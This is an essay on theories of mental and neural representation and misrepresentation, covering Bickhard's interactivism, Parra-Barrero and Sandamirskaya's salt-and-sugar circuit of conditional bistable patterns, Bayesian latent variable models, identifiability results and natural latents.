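Bickhard requires only that detection be possible, so the verdict depends on which internal outcome the frog anticipates. If the outcome is the sensation of swallowing something, the pebble provides it and there is no error. If it is the later effect of digesting food, the pebble does not provide it, but the frog may have no way of connecting its hunger with that particular snap. Bickhard also calls an activity "unfaithful" to its nature if it does not help to keep the system going. Swallowing pebbles violates that standard, but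 if the frog cannot detect the violation, only a biologist can see the error, which is what Bickhard objected to in teleosemantics.

The predator that avoids droneflies because they look like bees raises a different difficulty. Interactivism explains the content well, since the predator anticipates that biting would lead to a sting, which is true of bees and false of droneflies. But the predator never tests this anticipation, because it avoids biting. The criterion therefore has to be that the system would detect the error if it acted, which is much weaker than requiring it to actually detect the error.

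Even this requirement may be too strong. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, published in *Mind & Language*, argues that it is unmotivated and cannot accommodate the representations that scientists propose to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. So if a state of the visual system misrepresents the lengths, measuring the lines does not correct it. One could reply that the relevant system is the whole person, who can detect the error by measuring. But an animal subject to the same illusion cannot measure the lines, and that seems a poor reason to deny that its visual system represents length.

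How we draw the system's boundary matters for networks too. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen about what interpretability can learn from this debate. One reader commented that a model's cat detector might fire on raccoons while later circuitry catches the mistake. The network would then correct an error that the detector could not.

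The philosopher Josefa Toribio offers a way to keep part of both intuitions by distinguishing "mindless misrepresentation" from "cognitive error", a fuller kind of error. In mindless misrepresentation, a system that is working properly gets something wrong but is not responsible for it. The frog with the pebble is an example of this, while a person who realizes that the snake was a rope has made a cognitive error. Detectable error then looks more like a sign of sophisticated representation than a requirement for all content.

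### Do anticipations already need content?

If the frog anticipated a fly in its mouth, it would already be representing a fly, and the theory would be using representation to explain representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a similar objection to several leading theories. Theories based on prediction, for example, start with a model whose states already carry expectations about the world and do not explain how any system first came to have such states.

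Bickhard agrees that the circularity would defeat the account if the outcomes were external, so he takes the outcomes in O to be the system's own later states. The system can point to such a state without representing it and choose an interaction to reach it. Whether it then enters that state can influence what it does next. Detecting a failure does not involve a further representation that something has gone wrong, so there is no regress.

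The reply works, but it requires very little of an anticipation. A computer program that tries to open a file and checks for an unexpected error code also pairs an interaction with a set of internal outcomes. A further condition is needed to make the unexpected outcome a mistake rather than just another state.

Bickhard bases function on self-maintenance. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting wax and drawing in oxygen, but it has no alternative when the wax runs out. A bacterium that swims while the sugar concentration rises, and tumbles when it falls, can switch between ways of staying alive. If an activity is supposed to help a system continue to exist and does not, it fails by that standard, whatever the system's ancestors did. The argument for detectable error therefore depends on a theory of biological function. Someone who rejects that theory can accept the account of pointers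 and outcomes without agreeing that they constitute content. An ordinary program does nothing to keep itself in existence, although Bickhard thinks that machines could have interactive representations.

The idea of an internal state may also make the account depend on an observer again. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that physical facts alone do not determine which conditions of a machine count as the same computational state, or where the machine's boundaries lie. They are arguing against the view that computation suffices for consciousness, and they draw on Bickhard to argue that finding computations in brain mechanisms does not give the mechanisms' states significance of their own. If they are right, whether a computer ended in a state in O would depend partly on how someone chose to describe it. Brette has a related worry about brains, which are continuously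 active and have no obvious end states. Replying that swallowing and not swallowing are physically different whatever anyone calls them would not settle the matter, because the theory also needs to identify the pointers.

### Cows, horses and bad predictions

Wentworth and Petersen discuss a cow at night that activates someone's "horse" state, and present teleosemantics as one way to explain why this is a mistake. A reader who did not accept that explanation proposed that activating a horse neuron in response to the cow is a mistake if and only if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer considers brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light reveals a cow, the observer was wrong.

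This account improves on the statistical theories because content depends on what the state leads the system to expect, not just on what triggers it. Two states with the same triggers can differ in content if they lead to different expectations. The account also avoids the appeal to history, which matters because we want to be able to say that someone mistook a star for a comet even if the difference never affected anyone's evolutionary fitness.

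Another proposal in the same discussion appeals to future selection instead of past selection. On this view, if a friend points out the cow's horns and the state stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response was a malfunction, but if nothing ever selects against the response, the state was a "horse or cow at night" detector all along. What a state means now therefore depends on whether someone happens to correct it later. The prediction criterion avoids this problem, provided it counts all the predictions the observer would make, not only those somebody checks.

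But wrong predictions do not always come from a wrong identification. Another reader imagined a man in 1970 who believes that fire is a release of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things. He might wrongly predict that a metal will lose weight when it burns, yet still correctly identify a campfire. Bickhard acknowledges the same limit on interactions, where a failure shows only that at least one presupposition was false, not which one.

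A false identification can also predict very well. The same reader mentioned an adhesive sold as "plastic epoxy" that people use just like epoxy, although chemically it isn't one. A buyer who believes the label will almost never be wrong about anything that matters. Under the prediction criterion, the belief counts as false only if we include predictions about chemical tests that the buyer may never have thought of. So the criterion measures usefulness unless something else determines which predictions belong to the concept.

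The predictions also have content. Expecting to see a horse when the light comes on requires a state that already means "horse". Bickhard could reply that the prediction is about the observer's own later visual states instead of a horse. One reader suggested something close to this, that people have no beliefs directly about the real world, only about how their observations so far bear on future ones. That stops the regress, but makes it hard to explain how a belief could be about the cow itself and not only about how the cow will look.

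A language model predicts text, so under the criterion it would make no error if it correctly predicted a false sentence, such as Petersen's example, "The earth is flat."

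## Conditional patterns of activation: the salt and sugar circuit

Evolution shaped the intestines to sense food and push it along, yet Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya deny that intestines represent food. If they did, they could also mistake something else for food. But an intestine that pushes a swallowed marble along hasn't mistaken it for anything, because it pushes whatever it meets. Someone who picks up a marble thinking it is a grape has made a mistake, because they expected something soft and sweet.

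Bickhard's frog also has expectations, but it represents an opportunity to eat. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya instead want a state to represent the fly, the grape or the salt itself, so they group expectations around a hidden thing whose presence would make them all come true.

### Patterns that hold if salt is there

Each of salt's effects belongs to a particular kind of encounter, which Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya write as a set of elements:

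{looking, white}

{tasting, salty}

{ate, too much, thirsty}

An element can be an action, a sensation or a circumstance. If salt explains the situation, each set should be either mostly present or mostly absent. For example, a person should notice a salty taste if and only if they are tasting salt. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya call such a set a conditional bistable pattern. It is conditional because it holds only on the assumption that salt is involved, and bistable because it has two stable states, ON and OFF.

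These patterns differ from the correlations in the statistical theories because they are conditional. Across everything people put in their mouths, tasting only occasionally goes with saltiness. It nearly always does if the substance is salt, but goes with sweetness instead if the substance is sugar.

Vision scientists use "bistable" differently, for cases such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Garcia-Duran and Hyafil (2025) explain the effect by strong links between the apparent depths of neighbouring corners, which push the whole drawing towards one reading or the other. The cube's two states are rival interpretations of the same drawing, whereas a salt pattern's are the presence and absence of an encounter.

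In the worked example, a pattern becomes applicable once half of its elements are present. If k of its n elements are present, the pattern is

- off when k/n < 1/2
- violated (applicable but incomplete) when 1/2 ≤ k/n < 1
- complete when k/n = 1

The elements of the pattern have no fixed order. Someone who ate too much salt should expect to be thirsty, and someone who is thirsty after eating salt should conclude that they ate too much. Bickhard's anticipations run only from an interaction to its outcomes, whereas here the action is one element among others, so the same pattern can be used both to predict outcomes and to infer what led to them.

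A system may infer a structure, such as salt, if at least one of the structure's patterns is complete, none is violated, and nothing unexpected has appeared. An element is unexpected if no structure the system currently infers would account for it. Salt shouldn't burn, grow mould or turn people blue, and the list of things it shouldn't do is endless, so no system could learn them all one by one. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya therefore treat anything outside the known patterns as evidence against salt by default.

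Suppose that someone knows only two of salt's patterns and keeps looking at the grains throughout:

| What happens | {looking, white} | {tasting, salty} | Unexpected element | May the person infer salt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees white grains | complete | off | none | yes |
| The person then tastes them, and they are salty | complete | complete | none | yes |
| The person instead tastes them, and they have no taste | complete | violated | none | no |
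| The person instead holds a match to them, and they burn | complete | off | burning | no |

The tasteless grains are the important case because they involve the kind of error that Bickhard demanded. The person first took the grains for salt, and finds out by tasting them that this was false. The grains haven't changed in the meantime, and nobody else has pointed out the mistake.

But sugar and flour are also white, so under this rule the sight of white grains equally permits the conclusion that they are sugar or flour. The result is also the same before and after a salty taste, even though the taste gives the person much better evidence. This is because the rule only sorts conclusions into permitted and forbidden, without degrees of confidence.

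### How the circuit works

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also simulated a small network that carries out this kind of inference for salt and sugar. Its top level has a concept unit for each substance, and its bottom level has units for the elements, such as "tasting" and "salty".

An ordinary artificial unit would handle the patterns badly because it adds up its inputs. "Looking" together with "salty" would excite it as much as "looking" together with "white". The circuit avoids this by giving each concept unit several compartments, modelled on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. A compartment becomes active only if both of its inputs are active, so one detects looking and white together and another detects tasting and salty together. Leaving out the strengths of the connections, the input to the "salt" unit is

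(looking × white) + (tasting × salty) + self-excitation − inhibition from "sugar" − total error

The self-excitation lets "salt" stay active when the evidence disappears, for instance when somebody puts the lid on the jar. "Salt" and "sugar" are alternative explanations of the same white grains, and the inhibition between them lets each unit suppress the other.

Brains contain competing states that sustain themselves. The review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) describes experiments in which mice were cued to make one of two responses after a delay of about a second. During the delay, activity in a premotor area moved towards one of two states. When experimenters disturbed this activity, it either recovered or jumped to the other state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong response. These results support the design of the concept units, although the mouse's two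 states guided a movement and did not have to represent a hidden substance.

Each element has two error units. One becomes active when the element is missing but should be there, and the other when the element is there but shouldn't be. If every unit is either on (1) or off (0), the expected value of "salty", as far as salt is concerned, is

E = salt × tasting

and the two error units compute

missing = max(0, E − salty)

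unexpected = max(0, salty − E)

When "salt", "tasting" and "salty" are all on, E is 1 and both errors are 0. When "salt" is on and the other two are off, as with a jar of salt that nobody is tasting, E is 0 and both errors are again 0. When "salt" and "tasting" are on but "salty" is off, the "missing" error unit turns on.

The sum of all the errors inhibits the concept units. Suppose the white grains taste sweet, and the circuit's patterns for sugar are {looking, white} and {tasting, sweet}. If "salt" was active, the missing "salty" and the unexpected "sweet" both produce errors, which weaken "salt". They also weaken "sugar", but "sugar" has two complete patterns supporting it and "salt" has only one. Once "sugar" replaces "salt", the sweetness is expected and the errors stop.

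The circuit differs slightly from the rule. Under the rule, a single violation is enough to reject salt, but the circuit adds and subtracts, so several complete patterns could outweigh one violation if the connections were strong enough.

The same arrangement can repeat at higher levels. "Salt" could have its own error units and be an element in the patterns for anchovies.

### Why have a unit for salt at all?

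A system could in principle respond correctly without inferring any hidden structure. It could use a table listing the right response to every combination of inputs, but a table for just 20 yes-or-no observations would need more than a million rows. A very large feedforward network with one hidden layer could also work in theory, but Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya think the number of possible combinations rules this out in practice too.

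A real system can cope because the same parts recur in many different things. Riots and ballet companies both contain people, and people and fish both have faces. Once a system has learned how to recognise a face and what to expect of one, it can use that knowledge wherever faces appear.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya add an argument based on the number of connections. Suppose a system knows N facts about salt and needs to get from any of them to any other. Connecting every fact directly to all the others takes about N² connections, while connecting each fact to a central "salt" unit and back takes 2N. For 20 facts, that is about 400 connections against 40, and for 100 facts, about 10,000 against 200.

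The figure of 2N, however, leaves out most of the circuit. If "white" simply activated "salt", and "salt" activated everything connected with it, the sight of white grains would also bring up thirst and cured meat. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say that context has to limit what comes up, and in their circuit the compartments and error units do much of the limiting. In patterns of two elements, each element needs a connection to "salt". Each of its two error units then needs inputs from the element, its partner and "salt", plus a connection back to "salt". That makes about nine connections per element, or 180 for 20 elements. This is fewer than the 400 that N² gives, and the number still grows in proportion to N as long as the patterns stay short. But with only four elements, as in the simplified salt example, the circuit needs 36 connections, while N² gives 16.

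A system without a central unit needs to connect only the features that depend directly on each other. *Lateral connections in visual hierarchy encode statistical structure to support perceptual inference* (Garcia-Duran, 2026) proposes that sideways connections in the visual system do this, so that compatible interpretations strengthen each other. A cube has eight corners, and each shares an edge with three others. Connecting only these neighbours takes 24 one-way links, compared with 64 by the N² formula. A central unit takes 16, only eight fewer.

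The network of neighbours would have no "cube" unit, but it could encode the same expectations about how a cube's corners fit together. If a state gets its content from expectations, the whole pattern of activity could represent the cube. So the wiring argument gives a reason to expect units like "salt" in an efficient system, but it doesn't show that a system needs such a unit to represent salt.

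Some philosophers reject the focus on single cells. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan think that talk of neural representation commits neuroscientists to "latent structures" that govern the behaviour of the whole organism and could take many physical forms. These structures would be vehicles, whereas Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use the term for contents, such as the salt in the jar.

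### Planning, prediction and surprise

Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake may walk around it, though it hasn't moved or bitten anyone, because they assume it has properties they can't currently see. The main practical advantage that Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya claim for inferring hidden structures is that a system can take such properties into account in advance, since the inferred thing has them whether or not anyone is observing them.

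It is less clear how the circuit would do this. If a person wonders what the grains would taste like, the system might turn on "tasting" without any actual tasting. Since "salt" is on, the unit that signals a missing "salty" taste would turn on too, which correctly identifies the taste to expect. But that error would also inhibit "salt", as if the person had tasted the grains and found them bland. To be useful for planning, the circuit needs some way to separate imagined elements from real ones.

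The same difficulty affects a proposal about motivation. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suggest that if a person needs to preserve meat, one of salt's error units could become active to show that salt is needed and missing, and the person could go and get some. In perception, though, a missing element is a reason to give up the concept, so someone who thought the meat was already cured should change their mind on finding no salt in it. Someone who wants to cure the meat should instead keep the goal and add salt. The circuit treats both cases as errors that inhibit the higher unit, so the absence of something needed for a goal would tend to switch the goal off.

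The account handles surprise better. Each element has a pair of error units that show what went wrong and in which direction, which is more informative than a single total error. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suggest that these signals could guide attention and learning, and regard checking for anything unusual as a hallmark of common sense.

The sum of the errors inhibits all the top-level concept units, so the errors don't show which conclusion is responsible for them. If the refrigerator makes a strange noise while someone is tasting salt, and the system has no structure that would explain the noise, "salt" loses support even though the noise is unrelated to the taste.

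### Who decides what belongs in a pattern?

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya set the threshold at one half without arguing for it, but their examples require a value above one third and no higher than one half. If the threshold were higher, tasting alone would not make {tasting, salty} applicable, and a bland taste could never count against salt. If it were one third or lower, thirst alone would make {ate, too much, thirsty} applicable, so someone thirsty after a run would have to conclude that the white grains on the table weren't salt.

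The same fact about salt can also lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how someone divides a situation into elements. If "ate" and "too much" became a single element, "overate", the pattern would be {overate, thirsty}. Thirst would then be half of the pattern, and the runner's thirst would count against the salt after all.

A similar problem arises when more than one object is present. Someone who tastes salt while looking at a brown table has "looking" without "white", which violates {looking, white}. The pattern should apply only when the person is looking at the salt, but nothing in the elements specifies that. A system would have to track which object each element belongs to before it could use the patterns, and tracking objects seems to require representations.

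The paper doesn't describe how a system would learn its patterns. If the designers supply them, the standard for whether "salt" is right or wrong comes originally from people outside the circuit. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya could answer that this doesn't matter, because once the patterns are in the circuit, a mismatch affects it regardless of who supplied them. That seems right for detecting errors, but it doesn't explain how an animal that starts without the pattern acquires it.

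The default against unexpected elements would make such learning difficult. Someone who has never seen salt melt ice and scatters some on a frozen step will see something that no known pattern explains. By the default, they should decide that it wasn't salt, but a sensible person would sooner conclude that salt melts ice. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) suggests a better way to treat unexplained observations. A weak one that doesn't recur may be noise, whereas one that keeps returning under the same conditions is more likely to show that the system's picture of the world is missing something. Since the ice melts every time, the system should still identify the substance as salt and add melting ice to the patterns it associates with salt.

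### Pink salt and potassium chloride

Himalayan salt is pink. Looking at it activates "looking" without "white", so by the rule it isn't salt, however salty it tastes. Real table salt also fails the test if the person tasting it has a numb tongue, and the system then registers an error even though it had identified the salt correctly.

The circuit can tolerate more exceptions than the rule because it adds up the evidence. If enough complete patterns support "salt", it might stay active even when the colour is wrong. But connections weak enough for the circuit to accept pink salt as salt would also make it accept some tasteless white powders. The simulation has only a few patterns, so it offers little guidance on how weak the connections should be.

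Whether the rule is wrong to reject pink salt depends on what the unit represents. In the paper's diagram, the "salt" node stands for "a white salty substance". On that reading, the rule is right to reject pink salt and to accept potassium chloride, a common salt substitute that roughly fits the description. It gets both cases wrong if the unit represents sodium chloride. The patterns in the diagram fit the first reading better, and by that standard the unit represents a combination of appearances more than a substance.

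More patterns would rule out more candidates. Potassium chloride, for example, tastes somewhat bitter, and a chemist knows many other tests. But some imitation could in principle pass any number of tests, just as the adhesive sold as epoxy satisfies everyone who uses it.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya call their rule a heuristic, which suggests that whether a substance is salt is a fact the rule can get wrong. They also write that a system assumes a hidden structure to have its properties "objectively". If so, the patterns are evidence of salt, and something else must make the unit represent salt in particular.

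The most likely candidate is the cause of the patterns. Whiteness, saltiness and thirst tend to go together in a person's experience because the same substance usually causes them all. On this view, "salt" means that substance, and the system can misclassify both pink salt and potassium chloride. Ryder's model, in which cortical cells respond to the hidden sources of correlations, uses a similar idea. This would bring back a causal theory, but a better one than the theory that a unit represents whatever makes it fire, because content would depend on the cause of a whole cluster of effects. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya don't take this step, but their account seems to need it to explain how a unit represents salt itself.

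### Does "salty" mean anything?

"Salt" gets its content from patterns that contain "salty". Where does "salty" get its own?

By Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's standard, a unit that only responds to a signal from the tongue represents nothing, because the signal has no hidden properties that the unit could be wrong about. They make the same point about a network that detects wrinkles. "Salty" could have content if it were a hidden structure with patterns of its own, but we would then have to ask whether the elements of those patterns have content.

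Baker and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty in the early visual cortex, where some cells respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small piece of surface texture. Conditional patterns could help separate these possibilities at the next level of processing. When the viewer moves sideways, new parts of a far object should come into view at its boundary with a near object, but not at a painted line. So a higher unit could represent a boundary, and sometimes do so where there is none, even though what the edge cell it relies on represents would be as unclear as before.

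The regress can stop, as it does in Bickhard's account, at states of the system that represent nothing. "Salty" would then be only a state that the system can be in. The pattern {tasting, salty} would connect two such states, and "salt" would be the lowest unit with any content. But this leaves "salt" with very little to represent. The circuit would predict only that one of its states accompanies another, and many things in the world could make that happen.

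Renaming the units shows how little the wiring determines what they represent. If "tasting" becomes "pressing the switch", "salty" becomes "light", "looking" becomes "touching the bulb" and "white" becomes "warm", the unit that used to be "salt" behaves just as a unit for a working lamp should, with every activation and error unchanged. In an animal, the unit must be about salt and not lamps partly because the "salty" state comes from a tongue. So the conditional patterns can't replace causal connections to the world. They add structure to those connections, which makes it possible for the system to be wrong in a way it can detect.

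### What the simulation shows, and what came next

The simulation's inputs are numbers that stand for perceived situations. The published code, EloyPB's *concepts*, is labeled a "toy model", and the paper presents the circuit as one possible example to make the proposal easier to understand. The circuit shows that simple parts, which have some support from neuroscience, can detect violations and revise a conclusion without a higher-level program that applies the rule. This matters because a definition like this one could have required machinery that no brain has. The simulation has only two concepts and no learning, so it can't show that the method works for thousands of concepts with overlapping patterns. It also isn't evidence that brains use the method, although Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suggest comparing the circuit with the wiring between the layers of the cortex.

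The paper appeared in June 2022 in Seeds of Science, a journal that specialises in speculative work. Its reviewers, called "gardeners", comment and vote on submissions, and the journal prints their comments with the articles. Acceptance means that enough reviewers found the idea worth publishing, which is a reasonable standard for a short opinion paper but a lower one than experimental support.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya ask neuroscientists to stop calling every signal that correlates with an input a representation. They want experiments that test whether a state can occur without its usual cause, as in planning or imagination, and whether it can produce error signals. As an example of how neuroscientists normally talk, they quote a statement from a paper Parra-Barrero co-wrote a year earlier, that cells in a rat's hippocampus "represent positions that were or will be reached".

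Parra-Barrero later returned to those cells, known as place cells, in the dissertation *Spatial navigation and the hippocampal theta phase code* (2023) and in a computer model. Each place cell is most active when the animal is in a particular place. Within each cycle of a brain rhythm called theta, the cells' activity seems to sweep along a path from just behind the animal to some way ahead of it. Parra-Barrero and Cheng (2023), in *Learning to predict future locations with internally generated theta sequences*, point out that external inputs drive the cells at every moment in some models of these sweeps, and write that such activity "cannot truly be said to predict upcoming positions". This objection is close to the complaint about the dominoes.

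In their own model, information about the animal's location arrives only briefly at the start of each cycle. Activity then spreads from cell to cell through the network's connections. They tested the model with a simulated rat on a two-metre track. The rat's average speed was 15 centimetres per second at the ends and 80 in the middle, and the model learned to sweep further ahead where the rat usually ran faster. The length of a sweep therefore depends on the rat's typical speed at that spot, not its current speed, so a rat moving more slowly than usual won't get as far as the sweep did. When the next cycle begins, the inputs pull the activity back towards the rat's actual location.

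The place-cell activity in this model runs ahead of its inputs, can mispredict where the rat is going, and returns to the right place, without separate units for "missing" and "unexpected". If that is enough for representation, error units are only one way for a system to detect its mistakes. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya could reply that the system has to register the mistake in a form that can guide attention or learning. The inputs in the place-cell model correct the activity, but they don't signal the error to the rest of the system.

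## Latent variables, generative models and prediction error

Latent variable models assign a probability to every possible hidden cause, so they provide the degrees of confidence that Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's rule for salt lacks. Many neuroscientists think that brains use such models, and some philosophers have based a theory of content on that idea.

A latent variable model has two parts. The prior, P(z), is the probability of each value of a hidden variable z before any observation. The likelihood, P(x | z), is the probability of each observation x if the hidden variable has that value. Together they form a generative model, since one can run them forwards by picking a substance according to the prior and then picking what a person would see and taste. Inference runs backwards, from observation to cause, by Bayes' rule:

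P(z | x) = P(x | z) P(z) / P(x)

P(x) is the overall probability of the observation, summed over all the values of z. The result, P(z | x), is the posterior.

Suppose an unlabelled jar holds salt with probability 0.5, sugar with 0.4 and flour with 0.1. All three look white, so looking leaves these numbers where they were. Suppose also that salt tastes salty 95% of the time (people have colds and numb tongues), and that sugar and flour do so 1% of the time. A salty taste then raises the probability of salt to

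(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.99

while a taste that isn't salty lowers it to about 0.05. The person mostly gives up on salt but keeps open the possibility of a numb tongue, which the rule couldn't do.

The face network of Higgins and colleagues is also a latent variable model. Its decoder defines the likelihood, and its encoder approximates the posterior. On this description, the activation of the "age" unit is an estimate of a latent variable. This may only be a way of describing the network, even though the word "estimate" suggests that the unit represents something.

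### The red ball and the green ball

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya agree that Bayesian inference often picks out hidden structures, but deny that using it is enough. They imagine a world in which an agent can only look at a red ball or a green ball and infer which one it is seeing. Bayes' rule works here. If ball A always looks red, the posterior for ball A is 1 after the agent sees red. But "ball A" is then hardly more than another name for "looks red". The agent has nothing to be wrong about, because the ball has no further properties that could turn out to be missing.

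Adding noise doesn't help by itself. Suppose that in dim light ball A looks red 90% of the time and ball B looks red 10% of the time. An outside observer could now catch the agent making a mistake, but the agent still couldn't detect it from a single look.

A second look at the same ball changes this. If the balls are equally common, seeing red on the first look raises the probability of seeing red on the second from 0.5 to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Inferring "ball A" now predicts something beyond the look that prompted it, and a run of green looks could overturn the inference. If ball A is also heavier, lifting the ball would be another test. So an inferred cause is more than a label when it predicts something other than the evidence for it and the agent can check that prediction.

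Even then the agent could do without a state for the ball. A table that gives 0.82 for "red after red" yields the same expectation and contains only looks. Such tables become enormous when there are many kinds of observation, and Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argued for a "salt" unit on these grounds of efficiency. The two-look world shows when a state for the ball would have something to represent, but it doesn't show that a successful agent must have one.

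### Why "tasting" and "salty" need a switch

The simplest latent variable model for salt is a latent class model. The hidden variable is a category, and the cues are independent of one another within each category:

P(x₁, x₂, … | z) = P(x₁ | z) × P(x₂ | z) × …

Conditional bistable patterns, the sets of elements that should be all present or all absent if salt is there, break this assumption. Suppose that people taste the salt in one out of ten encounters with it, and that saltiness accompanies every tasting and occurs at no other time. A latent class model with the right frequency for each cue gets their combinations badly wrong:

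| In encounters with salt | Actual frequency | Latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasting and salty | 10% | 1% |
| Tasting, not salty | 0% | 9% |
| Salty, no tasting | 0% | 9% |
| Neither | 90% | 81% |

The mistake ruins the most important inference, that a substance with a bland taste probably isn't salt. Suppose people taste flour as often as salt, and flour is never salty. The probability of "tasting, not salty" is then 10% for flour and, in the latent class model, 9% for salt, so a bland taste is hardly evidence against salt. The two probabilities are close because most encounters with salt don't involve the tongue, which makes missing saltiness normal in the model.

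The remedy is a second hidden variable, t, which is 1 if a tasting is under way and 0 if it isn't:

P(tasting, salty | salt) = Σₜ P(t) × P(tasting | t) × P(salty | t, salt)

Both elements are present when t is 1 and absent when t is 0, so no correlation remains between them once t is fixed. Each pattern needs its own switch, such as tasting, looking or overeating. A set of conditional bistable patterns is therefore a latent variable model with two layers, the substance and the switches. A modeller could drop the switch and use P(salty | tasting, salt), but that model wouldn't support the inference from saltiness to tasting, which the patterns allow.

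The translation does lose the ability to reject a candidate without comparing it to others. If a white powder turns people blue, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's rule rejects salt because nothing in salt's patterns accounts for the effect. Bayes' rule only compares the listed candidates. If salt, sugar and flour all give "turns people blue" the same tiny probability, their posteriors don't change. A Bayesian system needs either a candidate for "something else" or a way to monitor P(x), so that it can detect observations that are improbable under all its hypotheses.

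### When do the data settle the latents?

So far the hidden variables have come ready-made. A network has to find them in its data, and different choices can fit the same data equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data fix its latents up to changes that don't matter. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes the most favourable case as

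Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

Each learned variable Z_j is an invertible function ψ_j of exactly one true variable Z*, and π allows the learned variables to be in a different order from the true ones. A unit can meet this condition if it gives age in months or runs from old to young, but not if it mixes age with smiling. In a weaker version, the data determine only blocks of variables, so a group of units might jointly capture age and hair colour without any single unit capturing either.

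The data alone cannot guarantee even that much separation. To see why, suppose that age and smiling vary independently across faces, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

u₁ = (age + smile) / √2

u₂ = (age − smile) / √2

These are also independent and have the same bell curves. A decoder that first undoes the mixing and then draws the face will produce the same photographs with the same frequencies, so no collection of photographs can be evidence for one pair of variables over the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any independent continuous variables, not just those with bell curves, can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on all the old ones while their joint distribution stays the same.

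Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods designed to separate the latents and seven sets of images, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the latents well, but identifying those models seemed to require labels for the true factors. The theorem leaves room for separation in practice, but it implies that success depends on the method's built-in assumptions happening to suit the data. The face network uses a method from the same family, so if one of its units isolates apparent age, the photographs alone don't explain why.

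Later work has looked for assumptions that are both sufficient and plausible. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict their own internal code for the next observation without reconstructing the observation itself. An earlier theorem had shown that if the world's hidden state is Gaussian and drifts in a simple random way, such training recovers that state up to a rotation. A rotation is the kind of mixing that turned age and smile into u₁ and u₂. It does not harm prediction, but it would hamper a robot that has to slide a cup away from a knife, because if one internal variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also moves the knife.

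Zheng and colleagues remove the rotation by looking at which observations each latent affects, which they call its dependency footprint. Suppose an object's position affects observations 1 and 2, and its colour affects 3 and 4, for a total of four dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects all four observations, so there are eight. They search for the rotation with the fewest dependencies and prove that this recovers each latent up to order and sign, if no two latents have the same footprint and the latents' effects don't systematically cancel.

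This improves on the Gaussian case, where no statistic of the latents' distribution could have detected the rotation. The footprint condition can fail, though. If the observations are raw pixels, the brightness of the lighting and the position of an object that can be anywhere in the picture may both affect every pixel at some time, so their footprints would coincide.

Identifiability theorems also do not settle the dispute about age and wrinkles. They assume that the data came from a certain kind of model and show that the learned variables match that model's variables. But a photograph depends on a person's age only through how the person looks, so a model whose latent is "years lived", with some noise in how people age, can fit the same photographs as a model whose latent is "how old the face looks". Distinguishing them requires data that depend on years lived in some other way, such as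 medical records. The salt example included this kind of variety, because salt's effects appeared in different kinds of encounter.

### Latents that different models would share

If many models fit the same data, one can ask which latents would turn up in all of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. They prove that she has one exactly when her latent Λ meets two conditions:

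- mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The main example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of another chunk far enough away.

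Bob's latent must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, Alice's latent is something they have in common, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice's latent can then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The majority side is nearly always the same in both batches. Given one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the majority in the other is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then guarantees that, given the coin's bias, the remaining uncertainty about the majority is at most about 0.12 bits.

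Being salt is approximately a natural latent over two pinches from the same jar if someone looks at, tastes and dissolves each of them, because either pinch is then nearly enough to identify salt. Here X₁ and X₂ are each a bundle of observations, just as Wentworth and Lorell group the rolls of a biased die into two batches of 500. With single observations, redundancy fails because one encounter never reveals salt completely. Seeing white grains, for example, doesn't determine that they are salt. The switch for tasting doesn't need bundling. If the substance is salt, "tasting" and "salty" each reveal whether someone is tasting it, and nothing else connects them.

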